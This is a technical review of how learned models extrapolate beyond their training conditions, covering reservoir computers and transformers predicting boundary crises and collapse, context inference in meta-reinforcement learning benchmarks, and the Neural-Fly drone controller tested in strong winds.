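The logistic map changes regime once more at r = 4, where its chaos ends. At exactly 4, a state of 0.5 goes to 1 and then to 0, an unstable fixed point. At r = 4.01, the same state goes to 1.0025, then to −0.010, −0.041 and −0.170, and diverges to minus infinity. This is a simple example of a boundary crisis, in which a chaotic attractor touches the edge of its basin of attraction and disappears.

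Past the crisis, a trajectory usually doesn't collapse straight away. At r = 4.01, only states within about 0.025 of 0.5 escape. A trajectory lands there on roughly 3% of its steps, so it wanders chaotically for about 31 steps on average before it leaves. At r = 4.0001, this escape region is ten times narrower and the average wait is about 310 steps. During this wandering, called transient chaos, measurements look almost the same as before the crisis, so an observer can't tell from them that collapse has become inevitable.

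The same thing can happen in a model food chain, in which a predator eats a consumer that eats a resource such as plants. The parameter K is the resource's carrying capacity, the density it would reach if nothing ate it. Just below K = 0.99976, the predator's density oscillates chaotically forever, but just above, it oscillates the same way for a while and then drops to zero. *Machine learning prediction of critical transition and system collapse* (Kong, Fan and colleagues, 2020) plots each low point of the predator's density against the next one. Above the critical K, the plot has a small gap through which trajectories escape, like the gap around 0.5 in the logistic map.

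A model power grid behaves similarly. Its parameter is the demand for reactive power, which motors draw to maintain their magnetic fields. When the demand passes about 2.98983, the voltage fluctuates chaotically for a while and then collapses. Data from beyond such a crisis are hard to collect because the system soon collapses, so a useful model has to learn from the safe regime alone.

### Reservoirs with a parameter input

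Kong and colleagues gave a reservoir computer the value of K through an extra input that reaches every unit, much like the control input of Kim and colleagues. They fitted one readout to chaotic recordings from K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, then fed the model's predictions back as input and raised K until the predicted predator died out. The predicted critical value averaged 0.9997 over 500 reservoirs with different random weights, with a spread of 0.0004. The true value, 0.99976, is above the highest training value by about half the width of the training range.

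Predictions from single reservoirs were much less reliable than the average over many, and errors generally grow as the training values move away from the crisis. For the Ikeda map, a model of a laser pulse in an optical cavity, the predicted critical value averaged 1.00 over 1,000 reservoirs, with a spread of 0.01. The true value is 1.0027.

The reservoirs also predicted how long the food chain survives past the crisis, to within 2% on average. But Kong and colleagues measured the true lifetime 0.0002 beyond the true critical value and the predicted lifetime 0.0002 beyond the predicted one, so the comparison leaves out the error in the predicted critical value. At a fixed K of 0.99996, a reservoir whose critical value is 0.0004 too high would predict endless oscillation.

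Köglmayr and Räth later replaced the random network with a fixed list of polynomial terms in the current and earlier measurements, an approach called next-generation reservoir computing. They added the parameter, multiplied by a scaling constant, to every term. With seven training values, their model predicted that the power grid would collapse at 2.989819, and the true value is 2.989820. For the food chain, it predicted collapse at 0.99875, while their own simulation gave 1.00050, slightly higher than the value from Kong and colleagues.

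The result depended on the scaling constant. On the power grid, constants from 0.6 to 1.05 worked. A constant of 1.1 failed, but it also failed at some of the training parameter values, where a user could notice it. On the food chain, increasing the constant stretched the predicted bifurcation diagram towards the true one, but past some point the model no longer predicted the collapse. Köglmayr and Räth suggest choosing the constant with validation data, but the most informative data lie close to the crisis, where someone studying a real ecosystem may have none.

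### How a reservoir reproduces the crisis

A model that breaks down outside its training range would also appear to predict a collapse. Sisodia and Jalan (2025), in *Dynamics of reservoir computing for crises prediction*, therefore examined the internal dynamics of a 400-unit reservoir trained on chaotic recordings of the logistic map at r = 3.92, 3.93, 3.94 and 3.95. The reservoir's chaos ended at about r = 3.9985.

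They then searched the closed-loop reservoir for fixed points and found seven. One of the unstable ones corresponds to the logistic map's fixed point at 0, and the reservoir's attractor collides with it near r = 4. At r = 3.95 the true attractor never goes below 0.049, so this fixed point lies outside the range of the reservoir's training states.

The average survival time past the reservoir's crisis also followed the same scaling law as in the true map, where it is proportional to 1/√(r − 4) because the width of the escape gap grows with the square root of the distance from the crisis. The law only requires the long-run states to be evenly spread near 0.5. Sisodia and Jalan's derivation treats them as evenly spread everywhere, although they pile up near 0 and 1.

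The reservoir predicted the wrong behaviour after the collapse. Its trajectories settled at a stable fixed point instead of running off to minus infinity, and when Sisodia and Jalan spaced the training values more widely, a two-step cycle replaced the fixed point. Köglmayr and Räth's polynomial model made the opposite mistake on the food chain, predicting that predator density would fall to minus infinity instead of stopping at zero. No training recording includes a collapse, so the data don't determine what follows it.

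In the food chain, the attractor collides with a boundary that belongs to an unstable periodic orbit, but this mechanism has not been confirmed in a reservoir model of the food chain. Checking would require finding an orbit of unknown period among hundreds of dimensions and tracing the surfaces attached to it. Sisodia and Jalan could not do this even for a map with two variables.

### Transformers on the same task

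In May 2026 Zhai, working with Grebogi and Lai from the 2020 study, compared reservoirs with transformers on these systems. They trained the transformer on the same three values of K, giving it the state and the parameter at each of up to 512 steps. It forecast the safe regime reasonably well for four to five Lyapunov times, though its error on the food chain was 13 times the reservoir's. At K = 1.0, just past the crisis, the reservoir reproduced the extinction, but the transformer predicted continued oscillations.

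To measure how often this happens, Zhai and colleagues trained 50 models of each kind and ran each one from 20 starting recordings. They raised the parameter step by step from just above the crisis and noted where, if anywhere, the prediction collapsed. The fourth system in the table, the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, describes flame fronts, and its chaotic behaviour collapses to a regular travelling wave.

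| System | True critical value | Reservoir: runs that collapsed | Reservoir: average critical value | Transformer: runs that collapsed | Transformer: average critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99976 | 100% | 0.99986 | 38% | 1.14958 |
| Power grid | 2.98983 | 100% | 2.98983 | 0.1% | 3.02578 |
| Ikeda map | 1.0027 | 100% | 1.0073 | 0% | none |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 200.04 | 94% | 200.163 | 30% | 200.332 |

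The paper's claim that transformers consistently fail to capture the collapse is a little too strong for the food chain and the flame fronts. But when a transformer did predict extinction in the food chain, it did so at a K that was on average 0.16 above the last training value, or eight times the width of the training range. That is too late to be useful as a warning. A variant with a constant shift added to the parameter, as in the reservoir, predicted no extinctions and predicted a voltage collapse in 2% of runs.

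Zhai and colleagues scanned a wider interval for the transformers than for the other kind of model, which gave the transformers more chances to collapse. However, a run counted only if the prediction oscillated and then dropped, not if it went straight to a constant value. This rule may have excluded some transformer runs at high parameter values.

The scan also favours the reservoirs, because it starts just above the true crisis and cannot detect a model that collapses too early. The spread that Kong and colleagues found suggests that some reservoirs do, and in this test their predictions would look nearly perfect. The reservoirs' lead is too large for this to explain, but 100% probably overstates how reliable a single reservoir is.

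When Zhai and colleagues trained the transformers on 27 values of K instead of three, and on 21 values for the power grid and 31 for the Ikeda map, the predictions still oscillated past the crisis. Varying the network size from 0.7 million to 15 million weights did not help. Two large pretrained forecasting models, PANDA and Chronos-2, also failed, but neither could sustain the food chain's chaos even in the safe regime, so their failure is weak evidence about predicting crises.

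### A heuristic explanation

Zhai and colleagues offer what they call a heuristic explanation. A reservoir has an internal state that evolves by its own rule, so in closed loop it is itself a dynamical system. Changing the parameter input deforms the reservoir's attractor smoothly until it breaks up, as the real system's attractor does. A transformer, by contrast, is a fixed function from a window of past values to the next value. On their account, it learns to continue the oscillations in the window and uses the parameter only to adjust their size or speed slightly.

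The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because a transformer in closed loop is also a dynamical system, with the whole window as its state. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* writes out its transformers in this form. The architecture therefore doesn't rule out a crisis, and the explanation can at most be about what training tends to produce.

More specifically, the window may make the parameter redundant. Several hundred steps of a chaotic recording may reveal enough about K to predict the next step, just as an agent's position revealed the wind in Smirnov and colleagues' grid world. Training then does little to make the network use the parameter input. Past the crisis, the window still shows ordinary oscillations, and the network continues them. The power grid would be the worst case, because its three training values span only 0.0001. One could test this by pairing a window recorded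 at one K with a different K as the parameter input and checking whether the prediction changes.

Whatever the cause, this is a conditioning failure, since the transformer receives the true parameter value.

### Why a transformer succeeded on the logistic map

The transformer trained on the logistic map below its first bifurcation did extrapolate to regimes that were absent from its data. The two studies differ in at least six ways:

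| | Logistic map | Collapse tests |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values in training | Any value from 2 to 3 | Three, or up to 31 |
| Past states in the window | 1 in closed loop | Up to 512 |
| Weights | 8,304 | About a million |
| Parameter input | A separate token | An extra number attached to each state |
| States in training | Almost the whole possible range | The chaotic attractor |
| Change to predict | Local (period doubling) | Global (crisis) |

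(The settings table in the collapse study gives about five million weights. The sizes it reports for a smaller and a larger version imply a figure between 0.7 and 2.6 million.)

Of these differences, having only three parameter values probably does not explain the failure on its own, since having 27 did not help. Network size probably does not either, since the transformer that reproduced the Lorenz regimes had 525,824 weights, close to the size of Zhai and colleagues' smallest network. Supplying the parameter alongside the state is not an obstacle in itself, because the fully connected network in the logistic study took r that way and also produced seven period doublings.

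The global nature of the change does not rule out success either. The Lorenz attractor appears at ρ ≈ 24.06 through a boundary crisis in reverse, and a transformer trained only below that value did produce lasting motion between the wings above it. But its training recordings may have shown chaos that died out, whereas safe recordings of the food chain contain no extinctions. The food chain's collapse may therefore be harder to predict than lasting chaos in the Lorenz system.

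The evidence cannot separate the effects of the remaining differences, but window length is the most plausible cause. With a single past state, a network cannot work out r from the window and has to use the token. In *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos*, the long-run error above the training range was 0.028 with one past state, 0.034 with four and 0.130 with 255. However, no training sequence had more than 28 steps, and on the logistic map the 255-state networks were also poor inside the training range. The increase in error may therefore come from the unfamiliar length, and it doesn't show how a network trained on long windows would perform.

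The effect of state coverage is just as hard to isolate. Unlike the logistic transformer, the food-chain transformer had to predict a path through states far from its data. The reservoirs succeeded despite the same gap, so missing states alone do not force a failure, but they may affect one architecture more than another.

The logistic study could not have detected a collapse, because its scan stops at r = 4 and it clips every closed-loop prediction to between 0 and 1. A more direct comparison would give a transformer the task that Sisodia and Jalan gave their reservoir. The comparison would train the transformer on chaotic recordings at r between 3.92 and 3.95, remove the clipping, and test it at r above 4, first with a window of one state and then with hundreds.

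As of late 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated the comparison between transformers and reservoirs. *Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* discusses the comparison and argues that neither way of supplying the parameter, as a token or as a channel, is generally more expressive. It suggests that a fair test of the two would keep the rest of the network, the number of weights, the training data, the optimiser and the window the same.

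### Where reservoirs fail

The same laboratory has since released software for these predictions, with cautions that apply to all the results above. Rao, Zhai and Lai (2026), in *RC Prediction*, note that a finite simulation shows only whether a collapse happened during the run. At r = 4.0001 in the logistic map, a run of 100 steps would detect the collapse only about 27% of the time. A scan with runs that short would therefore tend to place the crisis beyond its true parameter value. Their software reports the run length, along with the last parameter value that survived and the first that collapsed.

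The software also distinguishes numerical blow-ups from physical collapses. It records an extinction when a species' density drops below a threshold such as 0.01, and a divergence when the reservoir's output grows beyond ten times its initial scale. Rao and colleagues recommend running many reservoirs and reporting the fraction that predict collapse. They add that forecasts outside the training range are not guaranteed to be faithful.

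A different weakness appears when a system has several attractors and the task is to predict which one a trajectory will reach. Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, studied the three-magnet pendulum that Norton and colleagues also used. They made the task as easy as they could by tuning each reservoir to a single trajectory and testing whether it could reproduce that trajectory.

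A reservoir needs a warm-up, a stretch of real data that brings its internal state into line with the system before the reservoir starts running on its own predictions. In these tests the warm-up had to last about six time units, and by then the pendulum had almost lost the energy to move from one magnet to another. With a shorter warm-up, the predicted trajectories swung wildly and did not settle at any magnet. So the reservoir could predict the outcome only when it was already nearly clear from the data, and doubling the reservoir's size did not help.

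This matters less for locating a crisis, because a user can warm up the reservoir on a long recording from the safe regime. It matters more for predicting when a particular ecosystem will collapse, or which of several states it will end up in.

Next-generation reservoirs need only a few data points to start, but Zhang and Cornelius found that they depend heavily on the terms the user supplies. With the exact formula for the magnetic force, the model predicted the right magnet from 98.6% of starting positions. When they shifted the assumed magnet positions by up to 0.01, about 1% of the distance between magnets, accuracy fell below 50%, compared with 33% for guessing. With general-purpose polynomials, most predicted trajectories diverged to infinity. All these models fitted their training data closely, but in closed loop they often sent even the training trajectories to the wrong magnet.

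Köglmayr and Räth also used polynomials that cannot represent their equations exactly, yet they located the crises well. This does not contradict the pendulum result, because the pendulum is an unusually severe test. Its basins are so finely interleaved that a tiny error in the predicted trajectory changes the outcome, whereas the position of a crisis depends on the overall shape of the attractor and its basin. A good estimate of the critical K is therefore not evidence that the same model can predict the outcome of an individual trajectory.

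## Simulated robots that must infer their own context

The models in the earlier sections only made predictions from recordings they were given, so a bad forecast of a food chain did not affect the food chain. A robot controller acts on the system it has to identify, so its mistakes also change the data it uses to infer its context.

### One task in many settings

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a reward and the next state after each action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that chooses its actions, to increase the return, the sum of the rewards over one attempt. For a simulated running cheetah, the state lists joint angles and speeds, the actions are motor forces, and the reward may be highest when the cheetah runs at a target speed.

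A contextual decision problem is a family of such tasks with the same states and actions but a different context c in each. The context can change the probability P_c(s′ | s, a) that action a leads from state s to state s′, the reward r_c(s, a), or both. Mass, friction and leg length change the transition probabilities, while a target speed or direction changes only the reward. A cheetah that should run at speed 4 obeys the same physics as one that should run at speed 8, so the agent can tell the two tasks apart only from the rewards.

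When nobody supplies the context, the agent usually infers it with an encoder. PEARL, a method from 2019, set the pattern. Its encoder turns past steps into an estimate of the context with a measure of uncertainty, and the order of the steps doesn't matter. The agent draws one context from that estimate, acts on it for an attempt, and then updates the estimate with the new data. Many later agents drop the uncertainty and use a plain average:

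z = average of E(s, a, r, s′) over the recorded steps

Here E is the encoder network, r is the reward, and z is a latent context vector that the policy receives along with the state.

### Data that depend on the agent's behaviour

An agent's data depend on its actions, whereas the examples in the linear regression prompts did not depend on the transformer's predictions. Suppose a cart has a mass of either 1 or 2 kg, and the agent measures its acceleration with an error of 0.1 m/s². A push of 2 newtons accelerates the cart at 2 or 1 m/s², so the two masses are easy to tell apart. A push of 0.1 newtons gives 0.1 or 0.05 m/s², a difference smaller than the error. An agent that pushes gently because it is unsure of the mass therefore collects data that do little to identify it.

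Offline meta-reinforcement learning adds another problem because it trains the encoder and the policy only on recordings of other agents. Suppose each task asks a simulated ant to walk in one direction, and a different trained agent made the recordings for each task. In the recordings for "north", the ant mostly walks north, so the encoder can learn to recognise the task from the walking direction and ignore the reward. A new agent that happens to set off northwards will then infer "north" and keep going, even if the rewards show that it should go east.

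*Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Luck and colleagues, 2026) compares several remedies. One earlier method, CSRO, penalises the information that z carries about the recorded states and actions. Another, UNICORN, requires z to help predict the next state and reward. Both build on FOCAL, which only trains the vectors to be close together for recordings of the same task and far apart for recordings of different tasks.

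Their results include a clear sign that an agent's own data can mislead it. In one environment, a simulated finger has to spin an object at a target speed that it isn't told. They scored the agents both starting with no data and after collecting three trajectories. All five rival methods did worse with the collected data. FOCAL's return fell from 747 to 610 and CSRO's from 774 to 632, while their own method's return rose from 943 to 967. When the finger isn't touching the object, its actions affect neither the rotation nor the reward, so those steps contain little information about the target. An encoder that averages over all steps dilutes the useful ones, which may explain the drop.

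### Speeds between the training speeds and beyond them

That method trains the encoder together with a prediction network. The network compresses each state into a latent vector, then uses z and the actions to predict the latent vectors and rewards of the next five steps, feeding each prediction back in. The error over all five steps trains the encoder, so z has to contain the information about the setting that the predictions depend on. Nakhaei and colleagues call this temporal consistency. Temporal consistency alone didn't separate the tasks well enough, particularly where only the reward varied, so they added a loss that pushes the z vectors of different tasks apart.

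They trained on 20 tasks per environment, with 1,000 recorded trajectories per task, ranging from random to near-expert behaviour. The table gives the average return on new tasks when the agent starts with z = 0 and updates z at every step. The familiar range is the range the training tasks came from.

| Environment | New values | Return, familiar range | Return, new values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, target speed | Between training speeds | 706 | 756 |
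| Finger, target speed | Between training speeds | 943 | 948 |
| Walker, target speed | Between training speeds | 786 | 773 |
| Cheetah, length and speed | Beyond the range | 935 | 866 |
| Finger, length and speed | Beyond the range | 972 | 887 |
| Walker, length and speed | Beyond the range | 937 | 788 |
| Walker, friction | Beyond the range | 578 | 474 |
| Hopper, mass | Beyond the range | 566 | 583 |
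| Ant, direction | See below | 756 | 411 |

The first three of the nine tests measure interpolation, although all nine are labelled "out-of-distribution". The cheetah trained at speeds from −10 to −6, −2 to 2 and 6 to 10 (negative speeds mean running backwards), and the new speeds lay in the two gaps. Across those three environments, the average return was 2% higher on the new speeds than on the familiar ones. In the three environments that varied both length and speed beyond their training ranges, the average return was 11% lower than on familiar values.

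Part of this contrast may come from task difficulty. The gaps leave out the cheetah's highest speeds, which are probably the hardest to reach, and that would explain why its return rose. The hopper's return also rose, although its new masses lay outside the range. The hopper is rewarded for moving as fast as possible, so its return depends on how fast it can move at each mass as well as on how well the agent generalises.

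The ant result is weak evidence about extrapolation. Nakhaei and colleagues list the training directions as −180° to 180°, which is the full circle, and the new ones as 180° to 270° and −270° to −180°. If these are plain angles, the training range already covers all the new directions. For example, 225° is the same direction as −135°. Yet the return almost halved, and one competing method's return fell from 367 to −211. Either the printed ranges differ from the ones used or something other than the direction caused the drop.

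Temporal consistency also helped more in some environments than others. It gave the highest average return on new values in eight of the nine environments. The exception was friction, where it scored 474 and the best competing method scored 485. The gain was large on the walker with new lengths and speeds, where return fell by 16% with temporal consistency and by 27% with FOCAL.

To find the source of the remaining error, Nakhaei and colleagues trained separate networks that received the true task number and compared their predictions with those based on z. The error from inferring the task was generally larger than the error from compressing the state or from imperfect prediction. This suggests that inference is the main problem on familiar tasks. The comparison doesn't show what goes wrong outside the training range, because a network can't use the number of a task it has never trained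 on.

### Entirely new manipulation tasks

Meta-World is a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm opens doors, presses buttons and pushes objects. When only the positions of objects and goals changed, the temporal consistency method succeeded in every test on some tasks, such as opening a door, but almost never on a few others. For several of those, such as assembling parts, the stored data may have contained no successful attempt to learn from.

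A harder version trains the agent on some kinds of task and tests it on five others, without telling it which task it faces. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Training tasks | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks | Best rival on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kinds | 83.5 | 15.0 | 5.5 |
| 45 kinds | 58.7 | 24.0 | 18.3 |

Nakhaei and colleagues conclude that more varied training helps. The evidence is modest, since the margins of error for 15.0 and 24.0 overlap slightly and two of the rival methods did no better with 45 kinds of task than with 10. Unlike speeds or lengths, tasks such as opening a drawer and turning a lock don't lie on a numerical scale, so interpolating between them has no clear meaning. The encoder can at best find a familiar task that resembles the new one.

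### Agents that know the context and agents that infer it

Some benchmarks let researchers compare agents that receive the true context with agents that have to infer it. CARL, a benchmark by Benjamins and colleagues, provides quantities such as gravity and friction as explicit inputs, most of which change the task gradually. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts*, by Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, adds abrupt changes. In some of its 14 environments, the motors may run in reverse or have their controls swapped, so the right action in one setting is wrong in another. Both motor directions occur in training, so only continuous quantities such as mass go beyond their training range in testing.

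Training used 20 sampled settings, the interpolation test used 20 more from the same range, and the extrapolation test used 20 from outside it. In the task where a point mass has to reach a goal, the training masses ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, and the extrapolation masses from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 1.5 to 2.0. The table gives average scores over all environments, scaled so that 1 is the upper limit set for each.

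| Agent | Training | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known context, as an extra input | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Known context, through a hypernetwork | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Inferred context, plain encoder | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Inferred context, stabilised encoder | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Inferred context, stabilised encoder and hypernetwork | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| No context | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

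All the encoders learn by predicting how the state will change. The stabilised version hides random parts of its input during training and keeps its output within fixed limits.

The agents performed no worse on interpolated contexts than on training contexts. From training to extrapolation, performance fell by 0.16 to 0.18 for agents that knew the context and by 0.16 to 0.19 for agents that inferred it. If poor inference were the main problem, knowing the context would have removed much of the loss. On average, then, either the policies used unfamiliar contexts badly or the new settings were harder for any policy.

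Some of the settings were certainly harder. In an environment where a cup has to catch a ball on a string, all six agents for which Benad and colleagues show detailed results scored between 0 and 4 out of 1,000 at the longest strings and strongest gravity, including the two that knew the context. In the five environments where one policy can serve every setting, the agent without a context scored 0.55 in extrapolation, against 0.56 for the agent given the known context as an extra input. Revealing the context changes so little here, as in Smirnov and colleagues' grid world, that these environments cannot test inference. The benchmark has no reference agent trained in the extreme settings to show what score was possible.

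### Telling the two failures apart

Three environments separate the causes better. Each cell gives the score in training and then in extrapolation.

| Environment | Known context, extra input | Known context, hypernetwork | Inferred, plain encoder | Inferred, stabilised encoder and hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 75, 65 | 78, 70 | 74, 42 | 78, 71 |
| Steering problem | 180, 126 | 183, 172 | 173, 152 | 183, 173 |
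| Pole balancing | 929, 731 | 934, 808 | 919, 862 | 972, 958 |

On the point mass, the agent with the plain encoder failed because it inferred its context poorly. With masses between 0.2 and 0.3, it scored 10 with one motor direction and 15 with the other. An agent that was given the mass scored 79 and 70, so the task was solvable. Stabilising the encoder, while still feeding the context in as an extra input, raised the scores to 79 and 74.

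Pole balancing shows a conditioning failure. The agent that received the true pole length as an extra input scored below 400 on the longest poles, which were more than twice as long as any in training. The agent with the stabilised encoder and the hypernetwork scored more than 940 on the same poles without being told their length. Knowing the exact length did not help the first agent, because its policy had never received such a large value in training.

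In the steering problem, the agent has to keep a number x near zero. Its action a changes x at the rate c₁a + c₂a², and both coefficients were between −5 and 5 in training. When x is too high, the rate has to be negative. With c₁ = c₂ = 5, the action −0.8 gives −4 + 3.2 = −0.8, which lowers x as needed. With c₁ = 6 and c₂ = 9, which are outside the training range, the same action gives −4.8 + 5.76 = 0.96, which raises x further. Two agents were given both coefficients exactly, so inference can't explain why the one that used them as extra inputs scored 126 in extrapolation while the one with a hypernetwork scored 172.

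An agent that infers its context can do better than one that knows it, because the encoder also affects how unfamiliar the policy's input is. In the point-mass task, the best agent's average context vectors for masses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 pointed in almost the same direction, while the vectors for the two motor directions stayed clearly apart. The encoder had kept the motor direction and dropped most of the information about mass. An unfamiliar mass therefore probably produces a familiar context vector, much as PHLieNet reuses the network for the nearest training value. This works when mass hardly affects which action is best. Arm length matters more in a harder task where an arm must reach a small target, and Benad and colleagues found that the context vector held more and more information about length as scores improved.

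They trained the encoder and the hypernetwork only on predicting movement, not on rewards. When they also let the policy's training signal update the hypernetwork, returns fell to nearly zero. They argue that an agent with the wrong motor direction seldom earns a reward, so early rewards are a poor training signal, whereas every step provides a prediction error. Training only on movement prediction would not suit Nakhaei and colleagues' speed tasks, because predicting movement provides no information about the target speed.

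Benad and colleagues also tested a version of PEARL with an encoder trained on prediction. In extrapolation on the steering problem and the environments with reversed or swapped controls, it averaged 0.65, close to the 0.64 of the agent that received the true context as an extra input. Although these scores are similar, they call the method uncompetitive in the environments with reversed or swapped controls, because it assumes that contexts vary smoothly.

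### Agents with a long memory

An agent can also learn to act from its whole history without a separate encoder, as a transformer does in in-context learning. Benad and colleagues tested Amago-2, a general agent of this kind with many more weights than the others in the comparison. It scored 0.79 in training and interpolation and 0.61 in extrapolation, the same as the agent given the known context as an extra input.

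Individual results varied widely around the average. Amago-2 had the highest extrapolation score on one of the two walking robots, at 2,619 against 2,296 for the agent with the stabilised encoder and hypernetwork. On the ball and cup it scored 493, below the 667 of the agent without a context, and it had also done poorly in training. Amago-2 processed its history with a recurrent network, because a transformer did slightly worse. Nakhaei and colleagues similarly found little benefit from a transformer encoder over simple averaging, though they compared the two only in the familiar range. The exception was the finger's target speed, where the transformer raised returns from 947 to 971. Neither study tested agents on the scale of large language models, so these results don't show whether much larger in-context agents would extrapolate better.

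### A bound on the loss from a shift in tasks

Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, proves a limit on how much an agent's average return can drop between its training tasks and the test tasks:

drop ≤ [√(2D) + √(2I/n) + √(2A)] / (1 − γ)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of training and test tasks. I measures how much information the shared weights hold about the n training tasks. A is the average information that each adapted policy holds about its own task beyond what the shared weights contain. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The limit on the drop depends on how far the tasks shift, how much the model has memorised, and how much each policy specialises.

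The divergence D splits further into parts for the starting states, the dynamics and the rewards. If only the target speed changes, the first two parts are zero. Liu presents this split as an advantage over earlier bounds, which treat the whole environment as a black box.

The bound is very loose as a numerical guarantee. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so neither a return nor a drop in return can exceed 1/(1 − γ). The bound is therefore informative only when the bracket is below 1, which requires D to be below 0.5. Suppose gravity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10 in training and 11 in the test. D is then exactly 0.5, and the first term alone allows the largest possible drop.

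If the training and test ranges don't overlap, D is infinite. Liu notes that the divergence can be unbounded, and it normally is in the experiments above. The cheetah's new speeds lay in gaps between the training speeds, and the walker's new lengths lay beyond its training range. D is infinite in both cases, although the cheetah's performance didn't drop and the walker's fell by 16%. The divergence measures whether two distributions cover the same tasks, not how far apart those tasks are, so the bound cannot distinguish interpolation from extrapolation.

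The last term also stays above zero no matter how many training tasks there are. Liu takes this as the reason meta-reinforcement learning can't be free of error even without a shift. But an upper bound above zero doesn't prove that the drop itself is above zero. A second bound avoids the divergence by covering only test tasks that are in the training set. This bound can get worse when researchers add training tasks unrelated to the test tasks.

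Distances such as the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to match another, would treat a nearby speed differently from a faraway one. Liu mentions a bound based on that distance for ordinary meta-learning but leaves it for future work.

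## A drone in stronger winds than it trained in

Extrapolation is easy to test in simulation, where a robot can fall over without damage. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, tested it on a real 2.6 kg drone with four rotors. They trained its model in winds of up to 6.1 m/s and flew it in winds of up to 12.1 m/s. The wind is the context, but the controller doesn't receive it as an input and has to infer its effect during the flight.

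### Shared features and twelve coefficients

The controller starts with a standard model of the drone's weight and thrust. The remaining force, f, comes mostly from the air. Multiplying the drone's measured acceleration by its mass and subtracting weight and thrust gives a noisy measurement of f. The method, Neural-Fly, models it as

f ≈ φ(x) a

The input x holds eleven numbers that describe the drone's velocity, its orientation and the commands to its rotors. The network φ turns them into four features. The context a has twelve coefficients, four for each of the three directions in space. In flight the network stays fixed and only the coefficients change, so the model is linear in its context, like the sine-wave model built from two curves.

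A simple drag law shows why this form can extrapolate. Suppose the drag on a drone flying at speed v into a wind of speed w is k(v + w)². Multiplying out gives

k(v + w)² = k·v² + 2kw·v + kw²·1

The features v², v and 1 are the same in every wind. When the wind doubles from 6 to 12 m/s, the first coefficient stays the same, the second doubles and the third quadruples. A model that had learned these three features in light winds would be exact in strong ones. Real aerodynamic forces are more complicated, and the network has to learn its features from data.

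### Keeping the wind out of the features

For training data, O'Connell and colleagues flew the drone along random paths for two minutes in each of six constant winds, from 0 to 6.1 m/s, and collected 36,000 measurements in total.

A drone leans into the wind, so its orientation partly indicates the wind speed, much as an agent's position did in Smirnov and colleagues' grid world. A flexible network could therefore learn one force pattern for the steep angles typical of strong wind and another for the shallow angles typical of light wind, and use the same coefficients for both. Such a model would fit the training flights well, but it would apply the strong-wind pattern whenever the drone leaned steeply in light wind, for instance to accelerate.

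The training procedure, called domain adversarially invariant meta-learning, discourages this shortcut. Each round uses data from one wind. Least squares finds the coefficients that best fit 128 measurements with the current features, and the feature network then adjusts its weights so that the same coefficients also predict the force in 256 other measurements. Meanwhile a second network, the discriminator, learns to guess from the four features alone which of the six winds the data came from. The feature network minimises

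force error − α × discriminator's error

with α = 0.1. It therefore gains when the discriminator guesses badly, which pushes information about the wind out of the features and into the coefficients. On figure-eight flights outside the training data, the force error eventually became lower than without the discriminator. O'Connell and colleagues recommend a small α, because a large one can make the force predictions worse.

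### Correcting the coefficients in flight

The controller cancels the predicted air force and also pushes the drone back towards its path, in proportion to an error s that combines the errors in velocity and position. Fifty times a second it updates its estimate of the coefficients, â, according to the rule

dâ/dt = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs

where y is the measured air force. The middle term corrects the coefficients when the predicted force is wrong. P describes how uncertain the coefficients are and R how noisy the measurements are, so uncertain coefficients move quickly and noisy measurements count for less. The last term changes the coefficients when the drone is off its path. The first slowly pulls them towards zero, which keeps them stable when a flight provides little information.

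Suppose there is one feature with the value 2 and one coefficient, currently 1.5, so the predicted force is 3 newtons. The measured force is 5 newtons, so the error is 2 newtons. If the uncertainty and the noise term both equal 1, the coefficient changes by 2/(2² × 1 + 1) = 0.4 times the error, or 0.8. This single update raises the coefficient to 2.3 and the predicted force to 4.6 newtons.

### What the stability guarantee assumes

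O'Connell and colleagues prove that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the highest value over time of

C₁|d| + C₂|ε| + C₃(λ|a| + |da/dt|)

where the C's are constants, ε is the measurement noise and da/dt is the speed at which the ideal coefficients change. The representation error d is the part of the air force that the features cannot express even with the best coefficients. It measures conditioning failure, while the other terms concern how well the controller can infer the coefficients.

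The theorem does not limit the size of d in a wind of 12 m/s. It would hold even for a network whose features were always zero, in which case d would be the entire aerodynamic force. The theorem guarantees that the drone stays stable if d stays bounded, so extrapolation has to be shown by experiment. It also assumes that the drone produces exactly the force the controller commands, but the real drone has to tilt first, and O'Connell and colleagues measured delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds from computing and communication alone.

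### Tracking errors at twice the training wind

In the main test, the drone flew six laps of a figure eight 2.5 m wide and 1.5 m tall, at 6.28 seconds per lap. The table gives the mean distance from the intended path in centimetres. The varying wind ranged from 6.1 to 10.9 m/s, so the last three columns show extrapolation.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying wind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
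| Conventional, corrects accumulated error | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| Neural-Fly with a constant feature | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
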